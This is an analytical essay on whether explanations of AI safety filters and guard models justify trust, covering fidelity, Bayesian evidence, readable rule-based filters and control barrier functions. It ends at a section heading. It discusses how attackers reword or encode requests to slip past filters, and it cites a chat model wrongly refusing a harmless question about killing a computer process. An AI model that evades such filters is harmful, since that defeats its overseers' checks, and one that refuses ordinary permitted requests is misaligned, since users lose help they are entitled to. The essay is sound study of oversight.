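# Whether explanations of AI safety filters justify trust: fidelity, understandability and misleading explanations

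## Safety filters, their explanations and the meaning of justified trust

A safety filter allows, blocks or changes an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for safety reasons. It usually runs separately from the language model that answers the user, so an operator can adjust or replace it without retraining that model. Many filters now attach an explanation to each decision, which their developers offer as a reason to trust the filter. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) puts explainability first among the principles an effective filter must satisfy and calls it essential for building trust. Whether explanations justify trust depends on how filters work and on what it means to trust one for good reasons.

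### Where a filter sits and how it errs

A filter can check material before it reaches the model. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an input guardrail and counts as inputs both the user's message and whatever an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) retrieves or keeps in memory. An output guardrail checks replies to users and the tool calls an agent uses to operate other software. Input checks can save computation because, as *NeuroFilter* (2026) points out, they can stop an attack before the model starts computing a response. Output checks take longer because they have to wait for the model's text. Some operators use both. The filter around *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, checks both what users send and what the model answers. When an answer fails a check, the filter can prompt the model to repair it or replace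 it with a fixed text.

Actions need different checks from text. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of "rm -rf /", a Unix command that deletes everything on a computer's disk. A filter built to moderate conversation evaluates that string by the words around it, but the command is dangerous because the deletion is irreversible.

Some filters are lists of hand-written rules. Others are guard models, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. These are trained models, usually language models or smaller text classifiers. A guard model returns a verdict, its decision on one case, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A reasoning guard writes out its reasons, called a rationale, before giving its verdict. The reasoning guards in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a developer's written policy and the content to judge, and return a verdict and the reasoning. Writing a rationale takes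 time, so for its own products OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, and passes only the content they flag to a reasoning model.

Every filter makes two kinds of error. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses the standard definitions, in which a false positive is a safe prompt that the filter flags and a false negative is an unsafe prompt that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a filter blocks, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Neither figure means much alone, since a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

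A filter's measured error rates also depend on the test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for ShieldGemma on harmless prompts that deliberately include suspicious trigger words. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models on other material, found that the ShieldGemma series had a much higher rate of false positives than of false negatives. The labels used to count errors are also open to dispute. *GLiGuard* reports that a notable portion of its filter's false positives involved content that arguably should have been flagged.

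### One harmless prompt, four explanations

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a stalled computer process?", where "kill" is the ordinary technical word for forcing a running program to stop. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) made questions of this type famous with a test suite for chat models. The suite has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, pairing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", for example. The paper attributes wrongful refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Recent guard models can do well on this test, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for its own guard, Arbiter. The mistake is still easy to follow, so suppose that some filter makes it and blocks the user's question.

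One possible explanation is the rule "Block any request that combines 'how do I' with a verb of killing." If the filter consists of such rules, this one is the mechanism that blocked the question. If the filter is a guard model, the rule may belong to a surrogate model, a simpler model that engineers fit to imitate the filter and use to explain it. The guard model may then have blocked the question for quite different reasons.

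Highlighted words are another form of explanation. The screen might show "kill" in dark red, "stalled" in pale pink and the rest unshaded. The colours represent attribution scores, which rate how much each part of the input contributed to the verdict. Software can calculate these scores for an existing guard model, or developers can train the guard to mark words itself. Islam and Surdeanu do the latter, with one classifier for the verdict and another for the words that explain it. They use nearly the same example, in which "kill" should count as unsafe in "How to kill someone?" but not in "How to kill a computer process?" A red "kill" would point the reader to the word without showing how the filter interpreted it.

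A reasoning guard might instead produce a rationale: "The user requests instructions for killing. The policy prohibits help with violence. The request is unsafe." Such a rationale can sound sensible even when the decision is silly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies chat models rather than separate filters, includes a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process because one should handle "processes and their termination in a safe and responsible manner".

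The last form comes from inside a language model, which computes long lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from these activations. For the stalled process, it might report only "violent intent: 0.93". A probe can also serve as the filter or as part of it; *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with separate guard models. It is hard to know what the probe's number measures. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for synonyms that the writer can "murder" in an essay. One language model answered the request, but a monitor raised a false alarm over the word. When another model refused, the alarm came from a reading at a later position, which seems to have reflected the model's own refusal.

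### Who reads the explanation

People who depend on the same automated decision can risk different things. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of credit scoring, where the loan officer risks a borrower defaulting, while the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or charged a higher interest rate on it. The readers of a safety filter's explanation also risk different things.

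The blocked user has lost an answer. This reader wants to know what in the question caused the block, and whether to reword it or to appeal. For the stalled process a highlighted "kill" would probably be enough: the user writes "stop" and tries again. (The same hint would serve someone with a harmful request, which gives operators a reason to tell users less than they tell their own staff.)

A moderator reviews verdicts and can overturn them. They must judge whether each individual verdict is right, often with little time, and a mistake can let harm through or block a legitimate request.

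The developer cares more about what to repair than about any single case. OpenAI says developers can review its guard's reasoning to see how the model reaches its decisions, and it expects them to revise their policies repeatedly. A developer who reads that the text about the stalled process fell under the violence clause might add an exception for technical language, which would be wasted effort if the clause had played no part in the verdict.

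An outside auditor, who might work for a regulator or a customer, wants to know how the filter behaves in general, including on cases the company did not select. Islam and Surdeanu expect auditors and domain experts to check the reasons for a blocked prompt against company policy, ethical guidelines or the law. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues note that an expert who vouches for a system may not be affected by its decisions, while other people come to trust it on the expert's word. An explanation that misleads an auditor can therefore also mislead many people who never see it.

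### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automated equipment, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which for a filter means acting on its verdicts. Trust and reliance often go together, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect what people do. A moderator with a long queue, for example, may accept every verdict from a filter he thinks is poor. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether an explanation changed anyone's decisions.

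Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the person. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define it relative to a contract, a stated behaviour that the system is supposed to deliver. They count a system as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. On their account, a person trusts the system when they believe it is trustworthy in this sense and accept the risk of being wrong. "The filter is safe" is too vague to be a contract. "The filter blocks requests for help with violence and lets ordinary technical questions through" is specific enough, and blocking the question about the stalled process is a small breach of it.

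Trusting an automated system too much or too little can have serious consequences. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. They call trust calibrated when it matches a system's capability, and say it should also be specific to particular functions. Specificity matters for safety filters because their accuracy can vary greatly with the type of request. In *TRACE*, a guard model named PolyGuard-8B missed only 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Against attacks that disguise a request with a cipher or another encoding, its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, dropped to 29.89% on the final responses. A person could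 reasonably rely on that filter for plain requests but not for encoded ones.

Calibrated trust may still be due to luck, so its source matters. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose changing how well the system can keep its contract and checking whether the trust changes too. Their example is a user who trusts a system because its interface is polished. This user may often be right, because polished interfaces and good models tend to come from the same large budgets, but the trust would not change if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same.

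An explanation can work just like that interface. Imagine that an operator swaps a filter's guard model for a worse one and leaves untouched the component that words the explanations. If moderators trust the filter as much as before, the explanations had given them no good reason to trust it. Justified trust, then, is trust held for reasons that would be absent or weaker if the filter were unreliable. It still has to be the right amount of trust: Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, observe that a causal link between reliability and trust does not settle how much trust is due. (They also doubt that explanations contribute to a user's justified trust at all.)

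Overreliance means accepting wrong verdicts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the word more broadly to also cover handing over decisions that a person ought to keep. With filters, overreliance includes both upholding the block on the stalled process and allowing a harmful request marked "safe". The opposite failure is overruling correct verdicts.

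### Fidelity, plausibility and understandability

Fidelity, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the verdict. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it has fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers confuse the two, at some risk to the public. They describe a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees their fidelity. When a judge is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible explanation without fidelity may be the worst kind, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does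 not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish its fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also expect that no explanation will match a complex model perfectly, and propose treating fidelity as a matter of degree. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they have to use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

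Understandability is how well an explanation lets its reader predict what the filter will do on new cases. A printout of every number in a guard model would have complete fidelity but no understandability. The natural test is to ask people to predict the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and say what the model decided. A stricter version would use new inputs. For example, someone who has seen "kill" highlighted in the question about the stalled process could try to predict whether the filter will also block "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" or "How do I terminate a stalled process?"

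An explanation can help users make better decisions even when it lacks fidelity to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. This benefit depends on a correlation between how good the explanation looks and how well the model performs, which a model update could remove without any visible sign.

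An explanation can therefore justify trust in a filter only if it meets three conditions. It must match the mechanism that produced the verdict. Readers must understand it well enough to predict what the filter will do in other cases. And it must improve how they rely on the filter, so that they accept its correct verdicts and overturn its wrong ones, as with the stalled process.

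## When an explanation gives a reason to trust

The claim that explanations foster trust can mean that people will feel more confident in a system that comes with explanations, or that they will have better grounds for their confidence. Ferrario and Loi identify the conditions under which explanations would supply better grounds, then argue that explanations probably don't supply them to the system's users.

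### Trust as reliance without checking

Ferrario and Loi treat trusting someone as relying on them without monitoring them. An employer who reads every letter a new clerk sends does not trust the clerk. In what they call simple trust, a person relies on a system without monitoring it but has no view on whether it is trustworthy. Reflective trust is only the belief that the system is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines that belief with unmonitored reliance.

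On their account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it contributes to paradigmatic trust that is justified and warranted. The explanation must give the user good grounds for believing that the system is trustworthy. The system's actual trustworthiness must help cause that belief, a requirement they take from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues. The belief must then lead the user to check the system less than they would without the explanation.

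Their example is a medical AI and the doctors who use it. One doctor has worked with the system many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its logic with the engineers, so she rarely checks its output. A careful colleague also thinks well of the system but watches for obvious mistakes. An enthusiast has stopped checking because the interface is easy to use and his peers like it. A newcomer who has never used the system checks everything. Only the first doctor has justified paradigmatic trust, although the newcomer's caution is reasonable.

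Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can bring a user to this state. An explanation of an output does not show how often the system is right. It is most useful for examining an output that looks suspicious, which is a form of monitoring. A moderator who reads the rationale behind each block is checking the filter, and a more informative rationale gives him more reason to keep reading. Developers may use explanations to find and repair faults, but then tests of the repaired system justify relying on it.

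Ferrario and Loi see more promise in explanations if the thing to be trusted is the AI and its user together. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion, and the AI is on average more accurate than doctors with his experience. He asks which parts of the image mattered most to its prediction and finds that they lie far from the lesion. This gives him a good reason to follow his own judgement. The explanation makes the pair more reliable without making the AI itself more reliable, and the patient can trust the pair partly because the doctor does not trust the AI completely. The same could be true of a filter and the moderator who reviews its verdicts, though, as Ferrario and Loi accept, experiments are needed to find out whether moderators catch more errors with explanations.

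### Whether anyone should stop monitoring a filter

Their definition of trust fits a safety filter awkwardly, because a filter is itself a monitor. Operators install one because they do not want to rely on the language model unchecked. If they then stop checking the filter, they are relying on an unchecked filter instead of an unchecked model.

Some reduction in checking is unavoidable. If a filter judges a million messages a day (an invented figure), reviewing even 1% of its verdicts means reading 10,000. Ferrario and Loi's account allows for degrees of monitoring, so it does not require the operator to stop monitoring altogether. But harmful messages that the filter misses are harder to notice than harmless ones it blocks. A user whose harmless question is blocked may complain, while someone who has obtained a harmful answer has good reason not to report it. An operator who stops sampling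 the "safe" verdicts may therefore never learn what the filter misses.

How much staff reduce their checking should also depend on the type of request. PolyGuard-8B, for example, is a guard model that did poorly on encoded attacks, so staff would need to sample more of its verdicts on those than on plain requests. An explanation can help by showing which verdicts need another look. Staff would then use their checking time better, though they might not need less of it.

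The careful doctor is therefore a better example for a filter's operator than the one who rarely checks. Ferrario and Loi count her attitude as low trust because she still monitors the system, but by Lee and See's definition she could trust it and still check it. They disagree partly about what "trust" means. In practice, an operator needs to know how much checking they can safely give up, and whether explanations or test results are the better guide to that.

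### The case for relying on tests

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people should judge a system by how it behaves and do not need to know how it works. He builds on the idea of a contract and makes it more exact. A contract specifies the kind of data the system will face, the tasks it must perform on them and a criterion of success. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

P(the system meets the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

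Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports. A certificate for a filter might read: "The filter missed 3% of a random sample of last month's violent requests, so it should miss about 3% of similar requests."

Shen then asks how much access to a system people need to collect such evidence. They may be unaware that the system exists, know of it but have limited use of it, be able to run it at will, or be able to run it and also see how it works inside. Shen concludes that being able to run the system at will is enough, even without seeing inside, because a contract concerns behaviour and people with this access can observe the system's behaviour on any input. For complicated systems, seeing inside is not enough. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and there are programs whose behaviour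 nobody can determine without running them. Shen concedes that evaluating a system only by running it can take enormous effort.

Examples from medicine support this view. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. A convincing explanation can also support a bad treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent the disease from returning, but clinical trials eventually refuted it.

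The philosopher Juan Durán also looks for justification outside the algorithm, but he asks for more than a good record. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. Signs of reliability include the algorithm's technical performance, its use of established scientific knowledge and its acceptance by competent communities. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls this approach frequentist, but Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up.

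Durán's main example shows why he does not think accuracy is enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán treats as about 95% correct. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because the network classifies them as one, since facial traits are no basis for that belief. He does not think transparency would help, because tracing how the network reached its outputs would not justify them. A filter could likewise do well on a test by detecting a feature that happens to be common in the harmful examples, such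 as bad spelling.

### Attackers and rare failures

Past performance is a good guide when new cases resemble old ones. Shen distinguishes between estimating a system's performance and inferring it. Testers can estimate it directly if they have plenty of samples of the inputs the system will face. Otherwise, they have to infer it from other evidence. A hospital can often collect representative scans in advance, and tumours do not adapt to the scanner. But people who attack a safety filter choose new inputs because earlier ones failed, so the new inputs may not resemble the old ones.

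Serious failures may also be too rare to show up in a test. In a made-up example, testers try 3,000 attacks on a filter and none gets through. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass that test about 5% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. The testers therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate slightly below 1 in 1,000, at which the filter would miss nearly 100 of every 100,000 harmful requests. Even this calculation assumes that the test attacks are a fair sample of real ones. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and post it online, and the share of attacks that succeed may then rise steeply even if the filter stays the same.

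Operators should employ their own attackers to test a filter, and Shen recommends testing systems on unfamiliar data and on inputs chosen to make them fail. But testers can try only the attacks they think of or can generate by machine, so even if the filter stops all of those, the operator still doesn't know whether it would stop others.

Explanations do not necessarily fill the gap. According to Shen, they help most in exposing a system's limits. He mentions an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict, without testing new pictures, that it will make mistakes when the sauce appears without a spoon. Similarly, a developer who learns that a filter blocked the question about the stalled process because of the word "kill" can expect mistakes on other harmless uses of the word, and may suspect that a violent request in milder language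 would get through. It is much harder to conclude from explanations that a system can be trusted. Shen thinks even dozens of signs that a model has learned the right things would not show that it will perform well.

A filter's explanation can be a good reason to distrust the filter, but only a weak reason to trust it. Even the reason for distrust depends on the explanation's fidelity.

### A proposal to give up on explanations

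Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* against offering users explanations as a basis for trust. They criticize post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains a model that people cannot understand directly. They leave aside models simple enough for people to follow, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

One of their arguments is a dilemma about an opaque model, M1, and its surrogate, M2. If M2 matches M1 completely, then M1 was never opaque and M2 is unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, people need a third model, M3, to explain how M2 relates to M1. M3 will either match completely, with the same result, or require a fourth model, and so on without end.

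This proves less than the paper suggests, because an imperfect explanation with a known error rate is not a contradiction. People can use a map with a known margin of error without a second map to explain it. Engineers can likewise measure how often M2 gives the same verdict as M1 on new cases and publish the figure. M2 may still mislead, because two models can give the same verdicts without reaching them in the same way.

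Afroogh and colleagues make a stronger point about simplicity. Most readers cannot follow a detailed account of a large neural network, and an account simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts much of what the network does. Readers of the simple version may wrongly believe they understand the system. They also cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

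They also object that explanations describe the model while readers take them to describe the world, as when a doctor reads a highlighted patch on a scan as diseased tissue. This objection matters less for filters, because a filter's developer wants to know about the model. But a moderator could make the same mistake by treating the filter's rationale as independent evidence that a request is harmful.

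The authors propose a four-part programme in place of explanations for users. The most important part is verification, in which experts in the field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, certify its performance under stated conditions and keep records for audit. Ordinary users would then rely on the certified system much as patients rely on acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism scientists still do not fully understand. For AI agents, the authors want detailed logs, tamper-resistant audit trails and software that enforces policy while the agent runs. The other three parts are research on when an AI system's output counts as knowledge, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and continued study of the insides of models, for which developers would keep many of the current explanation tools.

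They also consider having experts check the explanations as a compromise, but reject this because experts who endorse an unfaithful explanation only lend authority to misinformation. Their objection assumes that experts would judge explanations by how sensible they sound. Experts who tested fidelity could refuse to endorse the unfaithful ones.

Certification would suit some of a filter's work. Experts could test the filter before release and sample its verdicts afterwards, but they could not review every verdict as it was made. Afroogh and colleagues admit that expert review may also cause delays and bring in the experts' own biases. A certificate summarizes tests, and attackers can get around it as they can any other test record. The paper considers only well-meaning users and notes that malicious ones might use explanations to find exploits. Its proposal gives operators a good reason to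 test more, but it does not settle what an explanation could add to the tests.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to answer that. Let S mean that a filter is sound, in the sense that it meets its contract, and let U mean that it is unsound. Let E mean that a reviewer finds its explanation convincing. The probability that the filter is sound, once the reviewer has seen a convincing explanation, is

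P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | U) × P(U)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reviewer starts out 80% confident that the filter is sound, and that sound filters produce convincing explanations 95% of the time. If unsound filters do so 90% of the time, a convincing explanation should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 81%, since (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.81. If unsound filters do so just 30% of the time, replacing 0.90 with 0.30 in the formula shows that confidence should rise to about 93%.

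| How often unsound filters produce a convincing explanation | Confidence after a convincing explanation | Confidence after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 30% | 93% | 22% |

An explanation can support trust in a filter only if it could also have undermined that trust. In the first row, the explanation gives no evidence about whether the filter is sound, because sound and unsound filters produce convincing explanations equally often. In the last row, an unconvincing explanation should lower the reviewer's confidence from 80% to 22%.

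Fidelity matters because a faithful explanation of an unsound filter tends to reveal a fault, though the reader must also be able to recognise it. A separate component that has learned to write plausible reasons, like the one Jacovi and Goldberg describe, makes explanations of unsound filters more convincing, so a convincing explanation becomes weaker evidence that a filter is sound. An easily impressed reader has the same effect. In one study that Afroogh and colleagues cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

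Reading more explanations may not help much either. Ten convincing explanations would raise the reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 87% if each were independent evidence of the weak kind in the second row. But if the same component wrote all ten, and would have written them just as well for a bad filter, the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The same rule applies to a single verdict. A moderator reviewing the blocked question about the stalled process can ask whether the rationale "The user requests instructions for killing" is more likely if the filter was right to block or if it misread the question. It is plainly more likely if the filter misread the question, so the rationale is evidence against the block. The dermatologist's highlighted image worked the same way. One bad rationale may be enough to overturn a verdict, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the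 filter is wrong.

Operators could measure how often reviewers find explanations of sound and unsound filters convincing. They could build some filters with known faults and show reviewers explanations from these and from sound filters, without saying which is which. The results would hold only for the faults they tested. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* proposes that developers of explanation methods state the uses in which people can and cannot trust their explanations, and these measurements could support such a statement.

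### Which premises need evidence

The argument from explanations to trust has some premises that no experiment can settle. People must decide what the filter's contract is, and so what counts as sound. They must also decide how sure they need to be before they check less, which depends on the harm that could come from missing a request or wrongly blocking users. And they must accept that trust ought to follow evidence of reliability, which neither Shen nor Ferrario and Loi would dispute.

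The remaining premises are empirical. Sound and unsound filters must produce different explanations, and whether they do depends on the explanation method and the type of fault. Readers must also notice the difference and change which verdicts they accept. A method could work for developers who have an afternoon for each case and fail for moderators who have ten seconds.

Finally, the explanation must give the operator information that tests have not. If thorough testing had already made an operator 99% confident in a filter, even the informative explanation in the table's last row would raise that figure only to about 99.7%. Few operators could justify 99% confidence against determined attackers, and an explanation that exposed a fault their tests had missed would be far more useful to them than one that confirmed a good result.

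## Readable rules and surrogate models

Some filters need no separate explanation because people can read the mechanism that makes the decisions. A keyword list blocks any message that contains a listed word. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements, and the first one that applies determines the verdict. A sparse linear model adds up points for a few features of a message and blocks it if the total reaches a threshold.

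Suppose a sparse linear filter gives two points for a verb like "kill", one for "how do I" and minus two for a computing term, and blocks any prompt that scores three or more. The question about the stalled process scores one and passes. "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" scores three and is blocked, a mistake that a reader could have predicted by adding up the points. Because the filter decides by adding these points, they explain every verdict with complete fidelity. But the list of points is readable only if it is short, since nobody can keep several thousand terms in mind.

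### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she holds that no explanation can fully match an opaque model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a reader cannot tell whether a particular case is among the other 10%. An operator can partly address this by running the model and the explanation on the same case and withholding the explanation whenever their verdicts differ.

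As an example of two models giving the same verdicts for different reasons, Rudin cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. In that case, a rule that mentions race could reproduce many of COMPAS's predictions without describing how it made them.

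Rudin also denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

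share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Rudin suggests that such short lists can do well because limited data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large collection of them probably includes a readable one.

### Objections from text and from attackers

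Most of this evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and prior arrests. A chatbot's filter receives free text, from which the relevant features are hard to extract. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, built a test set of paired sentences that differ by a few words. In one pair, Sarah either kills two birds with one stone by listening to lectures while jogging or kills a bird with a stone for fun. Another pair asks how to kill everyone with knives, either in the video game Counter-Strike or in the village. A list of violent words can't distinguish between the two sentences in each pair.

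A word-based filter might be less accurate than a guard model on some datasets. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees to imitate two guard models using important words. The tree for Llama Guard was 24 percentage points less accurate than the guard itself on BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled harmful and harmless material, and 33 points less accurate on SafeRLHF. On a few other datasets, the tree was no less accurate. A readable filter trained directly on human labels, rather than to imitate a guard, might do better.

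Publishing the rules also helps attackers. Rudin replies to the worry about gaming that a well-designed system gives people an incentive to improve. For example, someone who raises their credit score should become a better borrower. This reply does not apply to safety filters, because an attacker who rewords a request to avoid a listed term still wants the same harmful answer.

She acknowledges that readable models also take expertise and computing time to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. She considers requiring organisations to use a readable model for certain high-stakes decisions if it performs as well as the opaque one. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces an opaque model should report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. This would suit text filters better, and customers could then see whether the opaque model is more accurate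 and by how much.

### A speed limit near a wall

Control engineers use safety filters for machines, and some have mechanisms that can be written in one line. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes three parts: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding actions that fail the check.

Consider a robot driving towards a wall, with a filter that should keep it at least 2 metres away. If d is the distance in metres, the filter limits the speed v, in metres per second, to

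v ≤ 0.5 × (d − 2)

At 6 metres the margin is 4 metres and the limit is 2 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a command of 1.5 m/s alone. If the robot obeys instantly, it slows down as the margin shrinks and never crosses the 2-metre line. This is a simple case of a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition, in which h is the safety margin, ḣ is its rate of change and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero:

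ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. For the robot, h is d − 2 and α multiplies it by 0.5 per second, a rate that engineers choose. At 0.1 per second, the robot could move at only 0.4 m/s at 6 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting that makes a filter more permissive or makes it intervene earlier.

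The explanation "The distance is 6 metres, so the limit is 2 m/s" is exact. If the sensor reads 3 metres too much, the wall is only 3 metres away and the correct limit is 0.5 m/s, but the filter still allows 2 m/s and gives the same explanation. A robot driving at the permitted speed would then cross the 2-metre line after about 0.6 seconds and hit the wall after about 2.8 seconds. The explanation still has perfect fidelity because the filter computed its limit exactly as described, but anyone who trusted the filter because of it would be wrong.

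*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that a safety filter needs recent estimates of the system's state, with justified bounds on their error, as well as correct calculations. An exact rule can also protect the wrong thing. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a filter can keep its stated constraint while other parts of the system's state grow without limit. An explanation of the rule helps an engineer know to check the sensor and the choice of constraint, but it doesn't show that either is adequate.

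### Readable logic over unreadable scores

Some text filters use trained classifiers where a physical system would use sensors, and apply readable rules to the classifiers' scores. In Kang and Li's R²-Guard, the classifiers estimate the probability that a prompt belongs to categories such as self-harm, and that it is unsafe overall. Developers write weighted rules such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe".

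The filter considers every combination of yes and no for the categories and the overall verdict. It gives each combination a value:

probability of the combination from the classifiers' scores × exp(total weight of the rules it satisfies)

The final probability that the prompt is unsafe is the total value of the combinations in which it is unsafe, divided by the total for all combinations. For example, a filter might have one category and one rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. Suppose the classifiers score self-harm at 0.8 and unsafe at 0.5 (invented scores).

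| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the scores | Satisfies the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | Yes | 2.96 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | Yes | 0.74 |
| No | No | 0.10 | Yes | 0.74 |

The two unsafe combinations make up about 76% of the total, so the rule raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.76. In an example from Kang and Li, the rules raise it from 0.48 to 0.63 or 0.65, depending on the calculation method.

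The classifier takes the place of the robot's sensor here, and the explanation covers only the step from its scores to the verdict. A reader can check why a self-harm score of 0.8 led to 0.76, but not why the classifier gave 0.8. If the classifier had misread the same prompt and given 0.2, the same logic would have produced 0.55 with an equally clear derivation.

The rules improve the filter. R²-Guard averaged 0.869 across six test sets on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers gave 0.816. On the paired sentences, where a few words change the meaning, R²-Guard scored 0.758, not far above Llama Guard's 0.737. It also detected about 99% of harmful prompts under six attacks, compared with 75% for the highest-score method, but that test set contained no harmless prompts, so it could not measure false alarms. Kang and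 Li list the human effort of writing the rules as a limitation.

Other designs apply rules to readings from inside a language model. *GAVEL* (2026) lets developers combine detectors with AND and OR, for example to forbid A, or B together with C, while permitting C alone. *ConceptGuard* (2025) tests rules over concepts associated with attacks. One rule, which is easy to understand, blocks a prompt when at least a set number of these concepts are present. It stopped 82.8% of harmful prompts but also 41.2% of safe ones, too many for most operators to use it on its own.

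### Fitting a surrogate model

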